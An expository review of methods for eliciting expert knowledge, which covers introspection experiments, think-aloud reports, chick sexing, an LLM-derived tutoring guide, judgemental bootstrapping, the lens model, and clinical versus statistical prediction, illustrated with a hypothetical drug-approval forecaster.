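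Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they usually found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

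Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgements by working out what would plausibly have caused them. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read a file about a woman and rated how likeable, sympathetic, flexible and intelligent she seemed. The researchers varied which of five facts about her appeared in the file, then asked participants how much each fact had influenced each rating. They also asked people who had never seen the file to guess how such facts would influence someone.

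For the first three qualities, the participants' answers correlated only weakly with the real effects (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11). For intelligence the correlation was 0.94, but the outsiders did just as well, at 0.98. The two groups gave very similar answers throughout, so the participants seem to have been mostly reporting common beliefs about what ought to matter. Other psychologists later reanalysed the data and argued that the participants did have some insight into their own reasoning.

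Anyone who interviews an expert could use the same comparison to check the expert's answers. Suppose an analyst asks the drug forecaster which facts affect her forecasts most, and asks a well-informed outsider to guess what she will say. If the outsider's guesses fit her past forecasts as well as her own answers do, the analyst has not learned anything special about her judgement from the interview.

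These experiments are limited as evidence about experts, because most participants were students or shoppers making judgements in which they had no particular skill. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They make a partial exception for clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose stated reasons at least partly matched their judgements. They think these professionals were remembering rules from their training. If so, an expert's explanation is most reliable for what she was taught in words, which an analyst could probably find in a textbook.

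### What thinking aloud can recover

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks and when. They argue that people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Reports go wrong when people are asked about something they never attended to, because they have to guess. On this account, the shoppers had no memory of being influenced by position, so they could only offer a theory when asked about it.

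Ericsson and Simon don't expect a person's thinking to change much when she says aloud thoughts that are already in words, or when she has to put an image or a feeling into words first. Having to select certain thoughts or work out reasons can change her thinking if it makes her attend to things she would otherwise have ignored, and her answer may be an inference rather than a memory.

Ericsson and Simon would advise the drug forecaster to say whatever crosses her mind as she reads a file, for example that the trial was small, the firm has changed its chief executive, or the side effects look worse than last time. An analyst can learn much more from this than from asking her a month later why she tends to mark down small firms. Ericsson and Simon also trust particular details more than general claims. Someone's statement that he solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals is weak evidence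 that he did. His report is much harder to dismiss if he immediately names the goals and they fit the other evidence of how he solved it.

Thinking aloud works least well for skills people have practised most. Ericsson and Simon note that mental processes tend to become automatic with repetition, leaving few or no intermediate steps to report. A nurse who recognises an infection in a baby at a glance might, when thinking aloud, honestly say only that the baby looks ill.

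### A minute's instruction in sexing chicks

Chick sexing is a well-known example of a skill that experts cannot explain. Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks soon after they hatch, long before obvious differences appear. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide. They look at the chick's rear end and just see that it is male or female.

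Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found that short written instructions could teach people much of the skill of telling male chicks from female. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. The ones Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed had taken two to six years to reach their best, learning by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work.

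Biederman had looked at published pictures of the chicks' genitals on and off for almost two decades without working out how to tell the sexes apart. So he and Shiffrar went to see Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. He circled a bump the size of a pinhead. The psychologists compared the bumps and saw that the male ones bulged outwards, while the female ones were flat or curved inwards. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

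They tested this on students and academics with no experience of chicks, who sorted 18 pictures, half of them male. One group then spent about a minute reading a page that explained where to find the bump and what shape to look for. They sorted the same pictures again in a different order. Five professionals also sorted them.

| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Correct if each type appeared as often as in real flocks |
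|---|---|---|
| Novices before the instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice does not explain the improvement. Sixteen people who took the test twice without the instruction scored 59.0% the first time and 54.1% the second. They came from a different university, so Biederman and Shiffrar did not assign people to the groups at random, but the groups began with similar scores.

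The instruction also made the novices' mistakes more like the professionals'. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This rise suggests, more strongly than the higher score does, that the page described something the professionals themselves use.

The novices had not overtaken the professionals at their actual job. The pictures came from articles written around 1940 to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the professionals made no mistakes on the most common types. With a live chick, they can also press on the bump and watch its shape change. In one picture of a female, the camera angle made the bump seem to bulge, and all five professionals called the chick male. The novices also had not learned to handle a chick, which takes a good deal of dexterity.

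The job also demands far higher accuracy than 90%. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer had to be right more than 97.2% of the time to earn anything at all:

35 ÷ (35 + 1) ≈ 0.972

A novice with 89.8% accuracy would earn about 90 cents for every hundred chicks and owe about $3.57. Professionals estimated that they had reached 95% within a few months. They spent much of the following years learning rare types in which the usual difference is hard to see. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these types could shorten the process, but they did not test one.

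The instruction worked because a single feature, a bulge, separates most males from most females and is easy to recognize from almost any angle once a person knows where to look. Carlson knew where to look, and the psychologists, who had time to compare the pictures, found a simple way to describe what was there. Some of the sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy", so they had put part of the knowledge into words, but none of them remembered seeing a simple diagram during their training.

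Biederman and Shiffrar give a similar rule for tanks. In their drawings of seven models, a tank is Warsaw Pact if the rear of its turret is completely rounded, and NATO otherwise. They accept that some tasks have no such feature, so people have to weigh many cues together. Forecasting drug approvals is probably one of these tasks.

### Tutoring steps inferred by a language model

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two approaches in an experiment on how maths tutors reply when a child makes a mistake. Some novices received advice drawn from interviews with experts, and others received advice drawn from the experts' work.

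The advice from interviews came from an earlier research team, who had interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis, a planned way of drawing out the decisions behind skilled work. The resulting guide had three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the purpose of the strategy. Each step had a menu of options. The same team had also collected 700 real tutoring conversations that ended in a child's mistake. For each one, they had the novice tutor's original reply and the reply an expert said they would have given.

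Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to compare the replies and extract the steps in the experts' thinking. It produced an eight-step guide that began with identifying the mistake and acknowledging the child's effort, went on to explaining, questioning and giving an example, and ended with praise.

The model also wrote two guides for comparison. It wrote one from the conversations but had to use exactly three steps, like the interview guide. It wrote the other without the conversations, relying on its general training.

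Cho and colleagues registered the study in advance. They used an online platform to recruit 500 people in the United States who had no experience of tutoring maths, and randomly assigned them to five groups of 100. Four groups each received one of the guides and the fifth received none. Everyone saw three example conversations with expert replies, then wrote their own replies to five new mistakes. Cho and colleagues excluded people who did not follow the instructions or failed an attention check, which left between 85 and 99 in each group.

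GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness (how well it helped the child understand and correct the mistake) and for caring (kindness and concern). The researchers averaged the two scores and subtracted the average from the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake, so a smaller gap is better.

| Guide given to the novices | People | Average gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
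| Written by the model without conversations | 85 | 0.482 |
| Written by the model from conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.463 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 87 | 0.429 |
| Written by the model from conversations, with no limit on steps | 91 | −0.088 |

The novices with the eight-step guide came 0.517 points closer to the experts than the novices with the interview guide. On average, the eight-step group scored slightly higher than the experts, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that the two groups were equal.

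The model's guide did better than the one based on interviews only when the model had both the conversations and the freedom to use more than three steps. Neither helped on its own. However, each group saw only one version of its guide, so the comparison is between four particular documents. Another team's interviews might have produced a better guide.

Most of the improvement was in tone. With the eight-step guide, novices came 0.818 points closer to the experts on caring than with the interview guide. The difference on usefulness was not statistically significant, and the averages imply a gap of only about 0.2 points. People using the eight-step guide were told to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of their replies opened with a phrase like "Good try".

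Cho and colleagues see the result as support for Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. This seems too strong, because the expert tutors had mentioned encouragement. The interview guide lists it as one of about ten options, so a beginner could easily overlook it. The problem was closer to what Collins calls mismatched salience than to knowledge that nobody could put into words.

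It is also unclear whether the conversations were needed to produce this advice. In a companion test, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write the replies itself using different guides, including general tips from a college tutoring centre's website on correcting students. Replies written with these tips scored about as well overall as those written with the guide drawn from conversations, though higher for caring and 0.404 points lower for usefulness. The researchers did not give the tips to any novices, who might have improved just as much with them.

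The scoring has weaknesses too. GPT-4o both wrote the guide and marked the replies, though the researchers got similar results when they repeated the scoring with a model from another company, xAI. Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample of 40 replies. Their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so the scores are less trustworthy for usefulness, which matters more for learning. No child read the replies, so the study cannot show that the guide helps anyone learn maths.

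In the companion test, the quality of the replies was relatively low and unstable when the model had only one to three conversations to learn from, then improved and levelled off as the number grew. Newer models from Anthropic gave broadly the same results as GPT-4o. But with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker Anthropic model from 2024, the interview guide led to better replies than any guide the model wrote.

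### What an observer needs

Studying what experts do can reveal things that asking them misses, but it helps to have something to compare their work with. Biederman and Shiffrar had pictures of males and females side by side, and GPT-4o was given a novice's reply next to each expert's. An analyst might learn very little from just watching the drug forecaster read her files. He could give the same 50 files to her and to a junior colleague, pick out the ones on which they disagreed most, and ask her to mark the passages she had relied on, since she, like Carlson with his circles, may be able to point to what matters even if she can't explain it.

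An observer will also pick up habits that do no good. Collins notes that a visitor to a laboratory can copy an important habit without either person realising that it matters, and it must also be possible to copy an unimportant one unknowingly. In some fields people soon find out which habits help. Laser builders can see whether their laser works, and hatchery workers can check a chick's sex by cutting it open. The drug forecaster, though, would have to wait two years to learn whether a habit had helped.

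Nintil proposes passing on skill by showing learners a large library of examples with their context, without extracting any rules. Videos of a cook at work, for example, may teach people to see when a dish is done. Nintil offers this as a hypothesis, with only indirect evidence. If the method works, it could train more forecasters, but it would not produce an explicit model.

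## Statistical models built from an expert's own judgements

An analyst who has a record of an expert's judgements can fit a formula to them and use the formula in the expert's place. Psychologists call this judgemental bootstrapping. Because the analyst fits the formula to the expert's judgements rather than to outcomes, he can build it before the outcomes are known. For the drug forecaster, this would take four steps.

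1. He lists the cues she uses and turns each into a number. He might score the trial result from 0 to 3, count the firm's past approvals up to 3, and enter 1 for a safety warning or 0 for none.
2. He gives her a hundred or more files and records her forecast for each.
3. He runs a regression, a calculation that finds the weights that bring the formula's answers as close as possible to hers. Suppose the result is: forecast (%) = 10 + 12 × trial result + 4 × past approvals − 14 × safety warning.
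4. He uses the formula on new drugs. A drug with a trial score of 2, three past approvals and a safety warning gets 10 + 24 + 12 − 14 = 32%.

The forecaster never has to explain her reasons, so it doesn't matter if she is wrong about them. If trial results sway her more than she realises, the weight of 12 will reflect that. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explained why the formula might even be more accurate than the person it models. A clinician "has his days", when boredom, tiredness or a distraction leads him to judge a case differently than he otherwise would. This variation has nothing to do with the patient, so it can only make him less accurate. The formula removes it by applying his usual weights to every case.

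The formula also leaves out any valid part of the forecaster's reasoning that a weighted sum cannot express. The forecaster may treat a safety warning as decisive against a headache pill but minor for a cancer drug, while the formula subtracts 14 points in both cases.

To build these models, Armstrong (2001) suggests in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* asking several experts which cues they use, since one person may leave something out, and then cutting the list to about five, because regression can seldom handle more. He recommends using over 100 cases if they are real, and dropping any cue whose fitted weight has the opposite sign from what the expert believes. Where good records of outcomes exist, he would fit the formula to those instead of to the expert's judgements.

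### From corn judges to clinicians

The idea is about a century old. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, proposed using weighted formulas to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind", as Dawes recalls in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Armstrong traces Wallace's evidence to a 1917 study by Hughes, who had experts rate 500 ears of corn to predict the coming crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and Hughes's formula for a typical expert matched their ratings closely. But the formula's ratings correlated only weakly with the actual yield, partly because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts themselves were, so his study cannot show whether the formula predicted the yield better than they did.

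Goldberg made that comparison by reanalysing judgements that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists saw 11 scores from a personality questionnaire for each of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, and rated how psychotic each patient seemed on an 11-step scale. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis, either of psychosis, which involves losing contact with reality, or of neurosis, which does not.

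Clinicians at the time believed that the meaning of one score depended on the others. If they were right and could read the pattern of scores well, they should have done much better than a formula that only added up weighted scores.

The formulas did slightly better than the psychologists. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas fitted to their ratings averaged 0.31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the person, and none of the other four beat their formula by much. To check that the formulas worked on new patients, Goldberg also fitted each one to a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest. The formula beat the psychologist in 72% of these comparisons.

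The gain was small, and Goldberg got a better result than the typical formula by averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists. This average had a correlation of 0.35, and a formula fitted to it did no better (0.33). But averaging requires every psychologist to judge every patient, while a formula needs one psychologist to judge perhaps a hundred cases and takes almost no work to use after that.

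### An equation for what the formula keeps and loses

Goldberg used an equation that shows when a judge will beat a formula fitted to her own judgements. It comes from the lens model, a theory in which people perceive the world only through imperfect cues. The psychologist L. R. Tucker gave it this form in 1964:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_s²)·√(1−R_e²)

All five quantities are correlations.

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes.
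- R_e is how predictable the outcomes are, measured by how well the best weighted sum of the cues fits them.
- R_s is how predictable the judge is, measured by how well the best weighted sum of the cues fits her judgements. Researchers call this consistency.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high if she weights the cues in roughly the right way.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if her departures from her own formula tend to be in the right direction.

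A formula fitted to her judgements is perfectly consistent, so its R_s is 1. The second term is then zero, so the formula's accuracy is G × R_e.

Suppose that G is 0.8, R_e is 0.6, R_s is 0.75 and C is 0.1.

Judge: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.661 × 0.8 = 0.360 + 0.053 = 0.413

Formula: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Her inconsistency lowers her accuracy by 0.12, from 0.48 to 0.36, and her valid knowledge outside the formula adds back only 0.053. To beat the formula, she would need a C above 0.12 ÷ 0.529, or about 0.23.

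This makes it possible to measure the value of tacit knowledge that the formula misses. But C does not measure all of her tacit knowledge, because the formula keeps the weights she uses without knowing it, and those are part of G. C may also include knowledge that she could easily put into words, such as the rule about headache pills and cancer drugs. An analyst who finds a high C therefore has good reason to ask her about the cases where she departed from the formula.

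In Goldberg's data the average C was 0.08, and by the same calculation the typical psychologist would have needed about 0.13. But results varied between hospitals. In one group of 181 patients the average C was 0.19, and the psychologists beat their formulas by 0.20 to 0.13. In the smallest group, of 42 patients, C was −0.16, so the psychologists' departures from their usual weights made them less accurate.

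Nobody can calculate C or G without knowing the outcomes, and people use bootstrapping mainly because the outcomes are unknown. Someone who models a forecaster's views about 2045 has to assume that her C is low because other people's C has been low on other tasks. Camerer (1981) defends this assumption in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*. He combined the equation with data from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can apply it "blindly" when they have no outcomes to check it against.

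### The average gain for experts and novices

Later reviews mostly agree that the gain in accuracy is small but positive. Armstrong counted 11 comparisons in psychology, education, personnel, marketing and finance. The formula was more accurate than the judges in eight, less accurate in one, and tied in two.

In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks. They left out studies in which judges learned how accurate they had been, because professionals rarely find out. The formula was more accurate than the judge in 42 of the 52 tasks. The gain in this table is the formula's correlation with the outcomes minus the judge's.

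| Judges | Tasks | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Experts | 32 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| Novices | 20 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |

The interval for experts includes zero, so these studies do not establish that modelling an expert helps on average. Results varied widely by task. The gain from modelling was 0.05 for 123 physicians assessing the circulation of intensive-care patients, and between 0.16 and 0.24 for students guessing how long runners would take to finish a marathon. Six polygraph interpreters beat their formulas by 0.06. In the only study that gave experts and novices the same tasks, two experts and two students forecast temperature and rain, and the formulas did no better than either pair.

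The lens model equation suggests why experts might gain less. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) collected the equation's components for 249 tasks from 86 papers. For experts, a working version of the review reports averages of 0.17 for C, 0.68 for G, 0.74 for R_e and 0.83 for R_s. For novices, the corresponding averages are 0.03, 0.83, 0.81 and 0.79. With these numbers, inconsistency lowers an expert's accuracy by about 0.086 and knowledge outside the formula raises it by about 0.064, so switching to the formula gains only 0.02. The same calculation gives a gain of 0.13 for novices. Averages from different studies do not combine exactly, but the two results are close to the 0.03 and 0.12 in the table. On this evidence, experts know useful things that a weighted sum leaves out, but their inconsistency lowers their accuracy slightly more than this knowledge raises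 it.

A second analysis by Kaufmann and Wittmann complicates this. They corrected for measurement error and other flaws in a subset of 44 tasks, and the estimated gain rose to 0.23 overall, with 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices. The correction does not seem to have put experts ahead, because they already led in the uncorrected figures, with 0.13 against 0.02 for novices. Which group gains more probably depends on which tasks they included and how they averaged them. Kaufmann and Wittmann say that the two analyses are not directly comparable and ask for more studies that give experts and novices the same test.

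### Formulas with random weights

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, at first explained bootstrapping much as Goldberg had. He thought that experts follow valid principles unreliably and that the formula extracts those principles. In a 1972 talk, he said he had been wrong.

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, describes the test that changed his mind. If the formula works because it captures an expert's wisdom, the expert's weights should do better than random ones. He had a research assistant build 10,000 formulas for each task, with random weights but with each cue counting in the right direction. A high test score, for example, always raised a student's predicted grades. Dawes also tried putting all the cues on a common scale and giving them equal weight.

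The 1979 article gives results for five tasks, one of which is Goldberg's. In two others, graduate students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students. The fourth compares an admissions committee's ratings with teaching staff's later ratings of the students. In the fifth, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness, and learned the right answer after each attempt. The figures are average correlations with the true answers.

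| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

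Random weights did better than the judges' own weights in three of the five tasks, and equal weights did better in all five. In the psychosis task, the weights the psychologists had formed through training and experience did 0.01 better than random ones. Most of the gain from bootstrapping therefore seems to come from applying weights consistently. The comparison with the admissions committee is weaker than the others because Dawes could base the committee's figure on only 23 of the 111 students.

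The judges' weights were clearly better than random ones only for the ellipses, where people had immediate and accurate feedback. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view of how people acquire skill, but the evidence comes from a single laboratory task.

Weights matter so little because formulas with quite different weights often give similar answers. If two cues, X and Y, are unrelated and on the same scale, a formula that counts Y double (X + 2Y) and one that counts X double (2X + Y) give predictions with a correlation of 0.80. That correlation rises to about 0.93 if the cues have a correlation of 0.5, and falls to 0.50 if they tend to conflict, with a correlation of −0.5. An expert's sense of what matters most is therefore more useful when the cues conflict, for example if the firms with the best trial results also tended to be the slowest to file.

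Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining the information. He cites a dispute in Denver, where the police wanted to adopt a hollow-point bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Each side argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers which qualities mattered, and they named three: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored each bullet on these qualities. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that was more effective than the one in use and less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. Dawes adds that only eight bullets were worth considering, since each of the rest was outright worse than another bullet. Any set of weights would have led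 to one of the eight.

An analyst could apply this to the drug forecaster by asking her only which cues matter and in which direction, then adding them up. This would take an hour, and she wouldn't have to make forecasts for a hundred files. The totals would rank the drugs, but someone would still have to decide what chance of approval each total stands for. The formula fitted to her forecasts gives a percentage directly, although that percentage is only as well calibrated as she is.

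### Inconsistency that professionals do not notice

If consistency accounts for most of the gain, it matters how inconsistent professionals are. A noise audit is one way to measure this. Through one, an insurance company that Kahneman studied learned that its underwriters disagreed far more than executives expected.

However, that audit measured disagreement between people, which bootstrapping one underwriter would not remove. Two underwriters with different weights would produce two formulas that disagree every time. Bootstrapping removes only one person's variation from her own usual practice. To measure that variation directly, the company would have to give her some cases twice without telling her. In one study in Kaufmann and Wittmann's review, nine nuclear-medicine physicians judged the chance of heart disease in 280 patient profiles, 60 of which were repeats, and the formulas gained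 0.07.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, estimated how much inconsistency reduces the accuracy of psychologists who assess candidates for management jobs. A consulting firm gave them records of 847 candidates at two companies. The psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then combined these into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

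They then combined the seven ratings using random weights instead of the psychologists' method. One version used the same random weights for every candidate, and the other drew new weights for each candidate to imitate a judge with no consistency. They ran each version 10,000 times.

| How the seven ratings were combined | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the psychologists | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
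| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| The same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

At Company B, the psychologists did about as well as a formula whose weights changed at random for each candidate. At Company A, they did much better than that kind of formula, but no better than one that applied the same random weights to every candidate. The psychologists may also have seen CVs and other information that the formulas lacked, which would make their performance less impressive.

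Yu and Kuncel could not study the psychologists one at a time, because each had assessed too few candidates. The results therefore mix variation within each psychologist's judgements with differences between psychologists. Either would hurt an employer, who has to compare candidates assessed by different people. But modelling each psychologist separately would reduce only the variation within each one's judgements.

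In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) report similar evidence from American judges. They trained an algorithm to predict the judges' bail decisions, which is bootstrapping with a more flexible formula, and concluded that a key problem is that judges respond to noise "as if it were signal". In other words, the judges had reasons for departing from their usual practice, but mostly bad ones. This would also explain why professionals do not notice their own inconsistency, since each departure seems justified at the time.

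### Asking experts for their weights

An analyst could save time by asking the expert for her weights instead of working them out. Armstrong describes a 1975 study by Cook and Stewart that compared seven ways of obtaining weights. In one, the expert divided 100 points among the cues, and in another she compared the cues two at a time. All seven did about equally well at reproducing the expert's decisions. Schmitt repeated the study in 1978 and found much the same. Armstrong concludes that analysts may as well use a simple method.

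This need not contradict Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people are often wrong about what influenced them, because a formula can closely match an expert's decisions even when its weights are wrong. A forecaster might say that trial results count twice as much as the firm's record when the reverse is true. Her stated formula would still have a correlation of 0.80 or more with her real one, as long as the two cues were not negatively correlated. So the studies support using stated weights to make forecasts, but they are poor evidence that experts know how they think.

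The difference matters more if someone wants to use the weights to train a successor or to look for bias. In that case, the analyst should compare both sets. If the forecaster gives the firm's record 10 points out of 100 but its regression weight is 40, she seems to rely on the record more than she realises, and that is worth discussing with her.

### Predicting where there are no records

Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, tried to extend bootstrapping to places or groups without outcome data. They give the example of an ice-cream chain that can predict sales at its New England shops and wants to open its first shop abroad. The expert picks a New England shop that seems similar to the new one and adjusts the existing model's prediction for it, using what she knows about the new country. When she has done this for enough cases, an analyst fits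 a formula to her adjusted estimates and uses it to predict sales at other shops abroad.

To test the parts of this method, Hardy and colleagues recruited 1,440 people in the United States through an online platform. Each person estimated the average high temperature in every month for three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Before estimating, a randomly chosen group could pick one of 18 large American urban areas and see a model of its temperatures. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for each city and used the curve in place of the estimates.

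| City to predict | Average error without help | Average error with the US model | Total reduction from the model and the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | 14.5°F | 9.7°F | 4.7°F |
| Elsewhere in the northern hemisphere | 15.9°F | 12.5°F | 4.1°F |
| In the southern hemisphere | 17.9°F | 15.9°F | 3.3°F |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the American model. Fitting the curve reduced the average error by only 0.75°F for people working alone and 0.63°F for people who had seen the model. It helped most in the southern hemisphere, where people knew least, and made no clear difference for American cities.

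The experiment did not test the last step of the method, which is what the ice-cream chain would need: using a formula fitted to someone's estimates for Sydney and Lima to predict Johannesburg. Hardy and colleagues fitted each curve to a person's estimates for one city and scored it on the same 12 months of the same city. Their results show that smoothing removes some of the noise from a set of guesses, though averaging the estimates for neighbouring months worked about as well. The participants were also members of the public, not experts.

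People's adjustments to the American model made predictions worse for American cities, where the model was already nearly right. But for cities in the southern hemisphere, the 10% of participants who knew most about weather improved on the model greatly, most likely because they knew that the seasons are reversed there.

### Errors that the formula copies

A formula can use only the cues that someone has turned into numbers. If a nurse's skill lies in seeing that a baby looks ill, a formula based on temperature and pulse will not capture that skill unless she scores the baby's appearance and the analyst includes her score.

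How the analyst scales a cue can also determine whether the formula beats the expert. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and their formulas 72%. For a while, this was the only published failure of bootstrapping. Goldberg noticed that a few firms had extreme values on some of the financial ratios. When he rescaled the ratios and refitted the formulas, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they came from. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time, more often than either the officers or their formulas.

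Bootstrapping also doesn't help when the expert's weights are wrong. In another study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored a number of features, and then rated how severe the disease was. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. The doctors' feature scores did predict survival when the researcher fitted a formula to the survival times. But a formula fitted to the doctors' ratings reproduced their mistake in combining the features, so it was no better than the ratings. Kaufmann and Wittmann put its gain at −0.01.

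Using more experts does not help if they all make the same mistake. Armstrong cites a study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. They treated suspiciousness as a sign of danger. It had a correlation of 0.49 with their predictions but −0.03 with actual assaults. A formula fitted to the average psychiatrist would have rated suspicious patients as more dangerous every time, whereas a less consistent psychiatrist would sometimes have ignored their suspiciousness.

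Forecasters have another reason for caution, because nearly all these studies measure accuracy by correlation, which does not detect poor calibration. If the drug forecaster's probabilities are too low on average, the formula's will be too. The formula's forecasts will also vary less around her average than her own do, because regression leaves out the variation it cannot explain. With an R_s of 0.75, they would be spread three-quarters as widely as hers. This would improve the Brier score of an overconfident forecaster and could worsen that of an underconfident one. The studies do not report which is more common.

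Such mistakes are at least easier to find in the formula than in the expert's head. Hughes could tell corn judges that they were overvaluing ear length only because he had a weight for it. If drug regulators publish enough decisions over the next few years, the analyst can check the forecaster's 14-point penalty for a safety warning against them and change that one number.

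## Comparisons of expert judgement with formulas, and of experts allowed to overrule them

When outcomes have been recorded, an analyst can fit a formula to them directly and test whether it predicts new cases better than the expert does. Psychologists call any fixed rule for combining cues mechanical prediction, whether its weights are fitted to outcomes, fitted to a judge's past decisions or chosen arbitrarily. They call combining the cues in one's head clinical prediction, even in non-clinical fields such as lending.

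Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians with formulas, and clinicians did better in hardly any of them. Grove, in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, credits Meehl with moving the question to the centre of applied psychology. Meehl also set ground rules for a fair test, which Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) restate in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*. The expert and the formula should have exactly the same data, and researchers should not judge the formula by its fit to the cases used to build it, since some of that fit is luck.

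Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania that compared interviewers' ratings with a formula. The interviewers met prisoners being considered for parole and rated their prospects under supervision, their risk of future crime and their potential for assault. The parole board made final decisions in 743 cases, followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one, and released about 85% of the prisoners. Within a year, about a quarter of those released had failed, for instance by absconding or committing a crime. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted these failures, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula using three facts that the interviewers also had (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) reached a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak.

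A possible defence of the interviewers is that the board did not release the prisoners they thought worst, so nobody knows whether they were right about those prisoners. Dawes and colleagues accept that a similar defence is available for almost any single study, but they object that critics need a different one each time and rarely support it with data.

### How large the formula's advantage is

Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, so saying that formulas seldom do substantially worse than experts is a little more accurate than the common summary that formulas beat them.

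When a formula and an expert are equally accurate, a much lower cost is still a reason to use the formula, as Dawes and colleagues point out. That reason is weaker when the expert has to see the person anyway, as a doctor usually does.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) makes the same comparison for employers and universities, using 25 samples from 17 studies. It excludes comparisons in which the formula used information the expert lacked. The figures are average correlations with the outcome.

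| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many of the studies they had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when a firm hires three applicants in ten, combining the information by judgement instead of by formula loses about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that the selection process could have brought.

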